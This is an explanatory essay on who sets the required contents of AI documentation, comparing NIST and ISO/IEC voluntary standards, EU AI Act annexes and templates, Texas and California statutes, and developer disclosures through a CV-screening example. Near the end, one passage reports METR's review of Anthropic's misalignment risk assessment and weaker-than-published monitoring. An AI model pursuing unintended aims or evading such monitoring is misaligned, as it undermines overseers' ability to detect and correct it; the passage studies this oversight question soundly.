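# Who defines what AI documentation must contain: standards bodies, regulators or developers

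## The documents in question and the bodies that could define them

AI documentation is a developer's written description of an AI model or system, covering its purpose, the data used to develop it, its test results and the risks that remain. Some documents are public, others go only to regulators, and others pass from one company to the next with the product. No single body decides what they must contain. Public agencies and expert committees write voluntary standards, legislators list required contents in law, and developers decide whatever the standards and laws leave open.

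Suppose a firm sells a system that reads CVs and ranks job applicants for employers. The firm licensed a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems, and adapted it with a few thousand past hiring decisions. An employer then notices that the system ranks women lower for engineering jobs. The cause may lie in the hiring decisions, which the firm knows, or in the supplier's far larger body of training text, which the firm has never seen. The choice of who defines the documentation affects what must be recorded about the training data and which of the two companies must record it.

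### Three kinds of document

The most familiar documents are model cards, which describe a model, and system cards, which describe a whole system. Developers usually publish them on the day of release. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), an explainer on an anonymous blog, traces model cards to a 2019 research paper and stresses that the company behind the model chooses what goes in them. In the example, the model's supplier would probably publish a card, but the screening firm might publish nothing.

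The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep technical documentation, a file on the system, for the authorities. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A high-risk AI system is one in a use that the Act singles out for strict duties. Hiring is one such use, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), so the screening firm would have to compile a file. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to do this before they sell the system, keep the file up to date, and show in it that the system meets the Act's requirements. The readers are national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that member states approve to assess products; the file need not be public. The duties for uses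 such as hiring begin on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026.

Two other documents pass down the supply chain, though neither has to reach the job applicant. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, the model's supplier must give the screening firm enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet the firm's own legal duties. *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the type and provenance of the training data. The screening firm must in turn give employers instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, these cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "when appropriate", relevant information about the data sets.

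Article 53 also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A supplier may therefore describe the same data in three documents: a public summary, a more detailed account for its business customers, and a file that the AI Office can request.

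The contents are in dispute because these readers want different things, and what helps one can hurt another. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, sets out the considerations. Test results that help a customer judge whether a model suits its purpose can also help an attacker. A clear description makes it easier for others to build on a model, which some companies want and others do not. Documentation takes staff time and can delay a release, although it can also speed one up by bringing together information scattered among teams. The draft also lists accountability, privacy and trade secrets. Amironesei and Dunietz do not rank these outcomes. They treat the same result as good, neutral or bad depending on who is judging, which is why it matters who decides the contents. In the CV example, a precise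 list of training sources would help the screening firm look for the origin of the bias, but it would also reveal a lot to the supplier's competitors.

### The bodies that could write the list

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is part of the US Department of Commerce. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* describes it as a non-regulatory agency that a 1995 statute made responsible for coordinating the federal government's standards work with that of the private sector. It writes guidance but cannot fine companies that ignore it. NIST says its AI centre, now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, works with developers through voluntary agreements and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Since 2025 NIST has also been preparing zero drafts, which are full first drafts of standards that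 it hands to a standards body. One of the two in its pilot project covers the public documentation of models and datasets. NIST describes the project as a response to repeated complaints that AI standards need to arrive faster and involve a wider range of people than standards committees usually attract.

The documentation draft is on its way to ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations that work through national members. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, has existed since 2017, and ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. SC 42 writes consensus standards, which are voluntary technical documents that the members of a standards body agree on without sustained opposition. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not what a product must be like. More than two dozen outside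 organisations have a liaison with SC 42, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Commission. NIST will have no privileged position there, and Amironesei and Dunietz expect it to be "just one voice among many".

Europe's own committee is JTC 21, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up jointly in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it by applying through their national standards bodies. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the committee's first standard for the AI Act from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. JTC 21 writes harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests to support an EU law. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and take no part in the drafting, but the Commission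 reviews the finished text before it gains any legal effect.

Legislators can also write the list themselves. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, set minimum contents in annexes to the AI Act and empowered the Commission to amend them as the technology develops. The European Commission's text of *Article 41* also allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies decline a request, miss the deadline or fail to address fundamental rights adequately, and no suitable standard is expected. Supervision has also begun. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

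Developers write the documentation under every arrangement, and they also decide what it contains where nobody else prescribes it. A law can leave much of that freedom in place. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced models, lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to verify what the companies claim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists New York and Illinois among the states that have since taken up similar frameworks.

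### How a text comes to bind a developer

A standard is binding only when something outside its text, such as a law or contract, requires developers to follow it. In a NIST draft or an ISO standard, "shall" marks a condition that a developer must meet to claim conformity, and a developer that makes no such claim breaks no rule by not meeting it.

Voluntary adoption binds companies least. A company follows the document because it saves effort or because its competitors do. The pressure to adopt can still be considerable. According to the National Law Review, NIST's guidance on AI agents is likely to produce de facto standards "even if not legally binding". With certification, an outside auditor compares the company's practice with a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate, which customers may ask to see. A company without one may lose business even though it has broken no law.

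A contract makes the contents an enforceable promise between two parties. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on what the supplier will tell the provider, what access it will give to the model and how else it will help. The agreement must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In the example, a small software firm and a much larger model company would have to agree on what the firm needs to know about the training data, and the larger company may well have more bargaining power. Article 53 exempts suppliers of openly licensed models from the duty to describe them for other businesses, unless the model poses systemic risk, but the rule on written agreements makes no exception for open general-purpose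 models. A firm that simply downloads such a model would therefore seem to need an agreement with a company it has never dealt with.

A statute can also name a standard, so that following it becomes a duty or serves as a defence in court. This gives legal force to a text that the legislature did not write. If the statute does not specify an edition, a later revision by the standards committee may change what the law requires.

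The EU's usual method is more indirect. Since 1985 its product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, as the Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, the law presumes that whoever follows it meets the legal requirements. This presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements the standard covers, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 40*. The standard remains voluntary, but it shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that a provider who followed it still fell short of the requirements. A provider with no such standard to rely on must describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation. The AI Act's standards are late, and so far only EN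 18286 on quality management has this status, which it gained on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert.

A direct legal duty applies to the screening firm without any intermediate text, so the firm cannot avoid it by declining to adopt a standard. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires the firm to explain how it used or modified other companies' pre-trained systems and, "where relevant", to describe the training data and its provenance. The firm must still decide what is relevant and how much detail about someone else's data will satisfy an inspector. Standards, templates and contracts might fill these gaps.

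### Four questions for comparing the routes

Standards bodies write and change documentation requirements by consensus, which takes time by design. In 2024 the JRC, the European Commission's research service, found that agreeing on new work for the AI Act had tested the limits of decision-making in the standards committees. A developer can revise its model card template in an afternoon, whether to add a useful heading or drop an awkward one.

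The bodies differ in who can vote and who can see drafts. Parliamentary votes are public, and NIST publishes the comments it receives. SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a user account, and companies that write their own rules give outsiders neither a vote nor access to drafts. The German standards body DIN (2026) held a public enquiry on the draft of EN 18286 until 20 April 2026 and sold the text from 149.80 euros, a small sum for a company but one that may deter volunteers. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that access to the work on these standards was still a subject of complaint in late November.

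How much of a text is required also matters. A long template of recommendations can oblige a developer to do less than a short list of duties. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), the forerunner of its documentation draft, NIST asked reviewers which parts of the templates should be required, recommended or merely informative. Phrases such as "where applicable" raise the same difficulty in statutes. In practice, the screening firm needs to know whether it can insist on an answer about the training data.

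Finally, a developer who ignores the requirements for what documentation must contain may lose a certificate or a customer, face a claim for breach of contract, be fined, or suffer no consequence. The effect of a penalty depends on its size and on whether anyone notices the omission. A buyer who refuses to sign a contract until the developer supplies the missing information may therefore achieve more than a regulator who never reads the documentation.

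There are three competing positions on who should define the contents. Supporters of consensus standards want the people who build and use AI to agree on the contents among themselves, so that the result is "grounded in operational realities", as Richards (2025) wrote to NIST for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Supporters of public authority want legislators and regulators to set the required disclosures and enforce them. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed this approach for companies' use of AI in developing new models. Others would leave the contents to developers, arguing that the companies that know a model best should decide what to write about it.

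## Contents written as voluntary standards by NIST and ISO/IEC

Before NIST began work on documentation templates, it covered documentation in its advice on managing risk. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, describes results that an organisation should aim for under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Several of these results call for records, such as documentation of the test sets and metrics used to evaluate a system and of the system's knowledge limits. The framework contains no template for these records, and organisations decide how long and detailed each one should be.

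NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It suggests more than 200 actions. One is to establish policies for documenting the origin and history of training data, with allowance for the proprietary nature of training methods. Another is to document a model's details, including data provenance, architecture, training algorithms and evaluation data. These items are close to the headings of a model card, but the profile does not specify how much to write about each, so one company might name every source of its data while another wrote only that the data came from the public web.

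ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for organisations that seek a certificate. An annex lists controls, measures that an organisation must either adopt or justify omitting. Control A.6.2.7 requires the organisation to determine what technical documentation users, partners, supervisory authorities and other groups each need, and to provide it. Control A.7.5 requires a process for recording the provenance of data, and A.8.2 requires the organisation to determine what information users need. The organisation makes these decisions itself but must keep evidence of them.

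A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within the scope printed on it. If the CV-screening firm held one, an employer could infer that the firm had a process for recording where its hiring data came from, but not that the record was complete or that the system ranked women fairly. This focus on the organisation is also one reason ISO/IEC 42001 did not suit the AI Act, which regulates products.

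Other SC 42 standards cover contents in more detail. ISO/IEC 12792, a transparency taxonomy from 2025, defines elements of information about AI systems and relates them to the needs of different readers. Companies that use its definitions should mean the same thing by the same heading, but the taxonomy does not require them to write anything under it. ISO/IEC 42005, also from 2025, gives guidance on assessing a system's effects on people and writing up the results. Neither standard is a template for a public model card, which NIST's zero draft is meant to provide.

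### From NIST's outline to SC 42

NIST announced the zero drafts project in March 2025. It opened the outline of its documentation draft for comment on 12 September and closed the consultation on 17 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025). Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes a listening session that NIST held early in 2026 with companies that use AI. The full draft, AI 300-1, appeared in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and calls the next revision "possibly final".

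NIST will then submit the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a new project and SC 42 accepts, committee members will revise the text and national bodies will vote on it. Under ISO's rules, projects can follow timetables of 18, 24 or 36 months, so a published standard before 2028 looks unlikely.

NIST sought wide participation and let anyone comment on the drafts by email, but the later stages take place in two committees, INCITS/AI and SC 42, where taking part demands much more time. Someone who persuades NIST to make a field compulsory may have to win the argument again there. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST expects to contribute heavily at that stage but not to maintain the document.

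### What the templates require

The draft AI 300-1 contains one template for datasets and one for models. Each has a few broad fields, which are required, recommended or optional. The dataset template has one required field, two recommended and four optional. The model template has one required field, one recommended and six optional. Two default profiles in an annex are stricter and divide the fields into more detailed subfields.

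| Field | Dataset template | Default dataset profile | Model template | Default model profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Required in some cases |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | No such field | No such field |
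| Design | No such field | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | No such field | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The base templates require only the field that identifies the dataset or model, so a document containing just a model's name and version would conform. The rules for arranging what a developer chooses to disclose are stricter. Information that matches a field must appear under that field, and unrelated information must not appear there. These rules would make model cards easier to compare and to search by machine, but not more complete.

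A profile adapts a template to a specific use, such as medical data, or to a country's policies. Anyone may write one. A profile can add fields and make optional fields required, but it cannot relax the base template's requirements. A developer that claims conformity must state whether it means to the base template or to a named profile.

The default profiles are less strict than their headings suggest. Under the draft, a required field with subfields only has to contain something. For example, the dataset profile requires the composition and provenance field but only recommends its subfield for data sources. The model profile also relaxes the requirements for describing a training dataset if the developer lacks the information or cannot reveal it. A certification scheme could close some of these gaps, because the draft allows such schemes to require recommended fields.

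In the CV example, suppose the screening firm and its supplier both publish documents that conform to the base templates. The supplier could name its model and stop there, because the training field is optional. The firm could identify its file of past hiring decisions without explaining where those decisions came from. An employer could not learn from either document why the system ranks women lower.

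The default dataset profile would give the employer more information about the hiring decisions than the model profile would. The firm would have to state what personal information the data are known to contain and what period they cover. Because the data have a defined task, it would also have to describe how it checked that they were suitable for ranking applicants. In the model profile, the field for earlier models that the current one is derived from is optional, so the firm would not have to reveal that it had built on a supplier's model. Results broken down by group, which could expose a gap between men and women, are also optional. A trade union or an employers' association could write a hiring profile that made both compulsory, but the firm could still claim conformity with the base template instead.

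The draft also does not cover whole systems. It defines a model as the architecture and parameters, without the software around them. Suppose the model scores men and women equally, but the firm's software then deducts points for gaps in employment, which may be more common among women who have had children. The templates would not cover the cause of the lower ranking.

NIST originally considered covering systems but dropped them in the 2025 outline, saying that researchers had studied system documentation less thoroughly. The July draft adds that NIST found no principled way to include some surrounding components, such as filters on a model's output, while excluding others. Both reasons are reasonable for a text that needs broad agreement. But developers already publish system cards, and the people AI affects deal with systems, so leaving systems out omits much of what an employer or applicant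 would want to know.

### The case for the templates and the objections

Supporters expect a common format to save work. Amironesei and Dunietz report that many interested parties, "most notably from industry", told NIST that standard documentation would take less time and expertise to write and to read. The American National Standards Institute says in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) that a standard would give small organisations a starting point if they cannot afford to develop their own templates. Neither source measures the savings, which are plausible for a firm that compares many models but less so for a large developer that already has its own format.

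International reach is another advantage. If SC 42 adopts the text, a company could prepare one document for customers in many countries, and the committee can draw on technical experts from all of them. Companies can also support the text more easily because it is voluntary. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, praised voluntary standards for leaving room for rapid technical change, and the July draft disclaims any regulatory intent. Progress so far does not support the argument by Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings companies and civil society together, that such efforts "can move at the speed of the technology". NIST took 16 months from announcing the project to publishing a full draft, and the committee stages have yet to begin.

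Business groups nevertheless thought that the 2025 outline went too far. Richards urged NIST to use less prescriptive language and to omit the types of algorithm, the number of parameters and the settings used in training. The July draft has a place for all three but makes none compulsory. Richards also warned that detailed documentation of training data could breach licences and expose companies to lawsuits. This is a real risk for developers, but an author could use the same details to find out whether a developer had used a book without permission. The weight of the objection depends on whether public documentation should serve people who may have claims against the developer.

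The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, proposed giving different readers different levels of detail in its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Extended Outline* (2025). The public would get a plain overview, business customers would get more technical information, and regulators might get even more. This would suit the screening firm, which could obtain details of the training data under a confidentiality agreement. It would be less useful to a rejected applicant or to a researcher who wanted to check the developer's account.

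By contrast, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, objected to the exclusion of whole systems because many serious risks arise from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. It cited several research frameworks for documenting systems as evidence that the field already exists, though it is young. The group also thought the guidance on governance was too thin and wanted more practical advice on what to document first.

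The July draft partly addresses these comments, though it still does not cover whole systems. It recommends a governance field in both templates, and the default model profile has a separate entry for each use of a dataset, such as initial training or later adaptation. The profile's robustness field covers both hostile inputs and changed conditions, a distinction the group had wanted NIST to clarify. The group also wanted developers to disclose overlap between training and test data, which can inflate test results, but the profile has no dedicated field for it.

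### Evidence from model cards on Hugging Face

Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, compared the templates in NIST's 2025 outline with the model cards developers already write on Hugging Face, the largest open repository of AI models. They counted about 2.3 million models there in December 2025. Roughly a third had no card, and the comparison used three samples drawn from the rest.

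They measured the share of cards with at least one heading that resembled a template heading, where a match on a quarter of the heading's length was enough. They also calculated the rank correlation between a model's downloads and the number of words its card shared with the templates. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Sample | Cards | Heading match, dataset template | Heading match, model template | Rank correlation with downloads |
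|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100,000th model, ranked by downloads | 16 | 31% | 44% | 0.31 |
| Most downloaded or most liked models | 39 | 56% | 54% | −0.04 |
| Models with fewer than 100,000 downloads | 92 | 35% | 35% | 0.33 |

Cards for popular models resembled the templates more often than other cards did, but nearly half of them had no matching heading. Bajcsy and Keyrouz describe a single match as the minimum for compliance. Word overlap rose with downloads in the two broader samples but not among the most popular models. In the sample of 16 cards, the correlation of 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The correlation for the 92 cards is more reliable, but it explains only about a tenth of the variation in the rankings.

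None of this shows that better documentation causes more downloads. Large companies have the staff to write long cards and the reputation to attract users, and a developer may expand a card after a model becomes popular. Longer cards also tend to share more words with any template, even if the cards are poor. The word matching looks unreliable too, because the study lists "available", "number" and "benchmarks" among the words that no card on Hugging Face contains, which is hard to believe of 1.5 million documents.

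Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest testing a model card more directly, by checking whether someone can get the model running from it. They also propose regularly updating the templates based on what the most popular cards contain. This might keep a standard current between slow committee revisions, but it could also entrench present omissions, since Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that developers describe their models more fully than their training data.

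### How Texas gives a voluntary text legal force

An AI statute in the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, in effect since 1 January 2026, names NIST's generative AI profile. The statute prohibits, among other things, developing or using an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A court cannot hold a company liable for a violation if the company discovers it through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the profile. Substantial compliance with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk also qualifies, and this presumably includes the NIST framework itself.

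To use this defence, a company must find the violation itself as well as follow the profile. A company that discovers the problem through testing or a complaint has a defence without following any framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. The defence therefore matters most for violations that a company cannot fix, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each. The screening firm might never need the defence, since the statute does not treat unequal results alone as proof of intent.

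The defence gives companies a reason to carry out the profile's documentation actions and keep proof that they did. It is unclear how many of these actions a company must carry out, because the chapter does not define substantial compliance with a text made up of suggestions. A court might have to decide whether a company that kept no record of data provenance still qualifies for the defence. Completing the AI 300-1 templates would probably not be enough, since they are not a framework for managing risk. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to explain how they draw on national and international standards.

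Texas law refers to the latest version of the profile, so a revision by NIST could change the conditions of the defence. The White House has already called on NIST, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent framework.

The defence also applies only to actions under the AI statute, so following the NIST profile would give a company no defence under that statute to consumer protection claims. Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged breaches of consumer protection law (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Congress could remove the defence altogether by passing a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

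## Contents listed in law, and contents left to AI developers

The EU's AI Act lists what documentation must contain, and these lists apply to companies whether or not they have adopted a standard. One list covers high-risk systems and two cover general-purpose models. A template from the European Commission covers the public summary of training data. California's SB 53 also requires companies to publish documents, but it lets them decide most of what those documents say.

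### The file on a high-risk system

Annex IV, in the European Commission's online text, has nine points. The provider of a high-risk system must describe what the system is for, how it built and tested the system, and how people will oversee it. It must also set out its risk management, record later changes and explain how it will monitor the system after sale. The file must also contain the test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

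The CV-screening firm would have to write down much of what NIST's templates leave optional. It must report the system's accuracy for the specific groups it intends the system to be used on, and the metrics it used to look for discrimination, so a gap between men and women should appear in the documentation. It must explain how it obtained, selected and labelled its data on past hiring decisions, so an inspector could see that the system learned from earlier recruiters' choices. It must also describe how its software components work together, which would cover a rule that deducts points for gaps in employment, even if the rule is separate from the model.

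Few people will read the file, because providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance without a notified body, and a national authority might not open the file until someone complains.

Small and medium-sized firms may supply the same information in a simplified way. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, extended this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 employees. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators did this because these companies face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms, and to ease the transition as companies grow. The German AI Association (2026) had welcomed the proposal as a correction of "disproportionate burdens" on smaller firms.

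Under the European Commission's text of Article 11, a firm that chooses the simplified route must use a form written by the Commission, and notified bodies must accept it. The form's design will therefore matter as much as the annex. If it has a single box for accuracy, an average could hide the screening firm's results for women.

Start-ups also complained about duplication. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) warned that companies in fields with their own product laws, such as medical devices and machinery, might have to document the same thing twice. Article 11 already allowed a single file for many such products. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, the Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular duties where another product law protects people at least as well.

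### The form for general-purpose models

The supplier of the model in the CV example has a separate list. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* requires it to record how it designed and trained the model, where the data came from, how it checked the data for biases, and how much computing power and energy it used. Suppliers of models with systemic risk (the most capable models, whose failures could affect society as a whole) must also record their evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing. Annex XII, which lists what suppliers must give business customers, is shorter.

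Neither annex specifies how much to write. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills this gap with a Model Documentation Form. The form is part of the code's transparency chapter, which was drafted by a group with Nuria Oliver as chair and Rishi Bommasani as vice-chair. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was adequate. Hill reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that nearly 1,000 participants contributed. Legislators chose the topics, outside experts turned them into fields, and companies decide whether to sign the code.

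The form also settles who receives each item. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes these fields:

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Figure | Range | Range |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the supplier cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
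| How the supplier obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design of the training process | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

Customers should receive the documentation items meant for them without asking, while authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and purpose.

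The screening firm would learn from ticked boxes that its supplier had, for instance, crawled the web and used synthetic data. It would not automatically learn what the supplier had done about bias, for which the form recommends a 200-word answer. It could ask, since signatories promise to give customers further information they need to meet their own legal duties, normally within 14 days, though signatories may still protect trade secrets. The firm would have a good argument for an answer because it must report on discrimination in its own file. If the supplier refused, the firm could complain to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a channel for such complaints from businesses that build on other companies' models.

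In one place, the form gives customers less detail than the law appears to. Annex XII in the European Commission's text includes the number of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, but customers receive only a range, such as 15 to 50 billion. The difference hardly matters to the screening firm, but it shows that the people who turn a legal list into a form can change what a reader gets. The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

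The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Companies outside the code must still show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply, according to the European Commission's text of Article 53.

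### The public summary of training data

The public summary is the only one of these EU documents that a job applicant or an author could read. The Commission wrote its template itself, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses and later comments from 111 organisations and individuals. Suppliers of openly licensed models must also complete the template.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires different amounts of detail for different sources of training data. Suppliers must name large public datasets. For web pages they collected themselves, they must name their crawlers and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from rightsholders, suppliers need only say that they have such licences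 and what types of content the licences cover, such as text or images. The summary gives the total amount of data in very broad ranges and does not reveal the mix of sources.

The Commission presents this as a balance between trade secrets and the rights of people whose data or work the supplier used. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* calls it a surrender, because the federation had asked for much more detail. A complete summary shows an author whether a supplier took a lot of material from a particular website, but not whether it used a particular book. For domains below the cut-off, the Commission only recommends that suppliers answer questions from rightsholders.

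The summary would also be of limited use to the screening firm. Suppliers describe the demographic characteristics of their data only where that information is relevant and readily available. The list of domains might suggest where a bias came from, but it would not show how the supplier filtered or weighted the pages.

### California's duty to publish

SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models against theft and decide whether a model is safe to release. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover, but each company sets its own risk thresholds and chooses its tests.

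Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may put all this in an ordinary system card. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

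The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because each company writes its own framework, precise promises expose it to more legal risk than vague ones, which give the attorney general little to enforce. The statute would not help with the CV example, because unfair ranking of job applicants is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The draft Senate bill that threatens the Texas defence would also put SB 53 at risk.

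A federal text may follow. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under the White House accord of September, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. It is unclear who will write the standards or whether they will cover documentation.

### What developers publish when they can choose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest comparison of what companies disclose. Its researchers score each company's main model on 100 indicators covering how the company built the model, what the model can do and how people use it, with one point for each indicator that the company satisfies. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found that the average had fallen to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies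 revealed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened after release.

Growing secrecy does not fully explain the fall, because the researchers also changed some indicators and added companies that had never taken part, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Even so, the scores do not support the idea that voluntary documentation improves steadily as the industry matures. IBM's result shows that a large company can disclose far more than its competitors do. The index measures only whether a company provides information, and a long document can still mislead readers.

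In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also persuaded METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied, which readers of the public report alone could not have known. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to let an outside group review the report, so the finding is evidence that voluntary openness is useful and that people should not rely on what a company chooses to publish.

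### Whether a legal list can keep up

Anthropic argued against detailed lists in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), saying that rigid government standards would do more harm than good because methods for evaluating models can go out of date within months. The proposal would still require large developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, but would give them considerable freedom over the contents, much as SB 53 now does.

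The EU's lists can change faster than this argument suggests, though not within weeks. The Commission can amend Annexes IV, XI and XII by itself after consulting experts from the member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Changing the Act itself through the Omnibus took eight months, from the draft of 19 November 2025, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, to entry into force on 27 July 2026. The template for training data took about a year from consultation to publication, while NIST took 16 months to produce a non-binding draft.

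Annex XI requires developers to report their evaluation strategy, criteria, metrics and results but does not name particular safety tests, so a company can adopt a new test without waiting for an amendment. If the list did name tests, even six months could be too long to wait. However, two companies can comply while reporting results from different tests, which makes their results harder to compare. Supporters of legal lists therefore have a stronger case for data sources and computing power, which every developer can report in the same units, than for evaluations of dangerous abilities.

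OpenAI stated the other main objection in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which withheld the model's size, training data and computing power because of competition and safety. This objection is stronger against public documents than confidential ones. The authorities and customers who receive information through the EU's form must keep it confidential, and the exact number of parameters goes only to the AI Office. The information could still leak, but the supplier's competitors could not simply read the answers.

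### Whether documents improve without enforcement

The duty to publish a training summary took effect for new models in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. This gap makes it possible to compare compliance with and without the threat of penalties.

Seven months into the gap, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. It reviewed five from other developers and gave all but Microsoft's a passing grade. It argued that wealthy companies could manage the task because small open-source teams had. The argument is convincing about cost but less so about secrecy, because a team that already publishes its data reveals nothing new by describing it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that the large companies were stalling while each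 waited for another to publish first.

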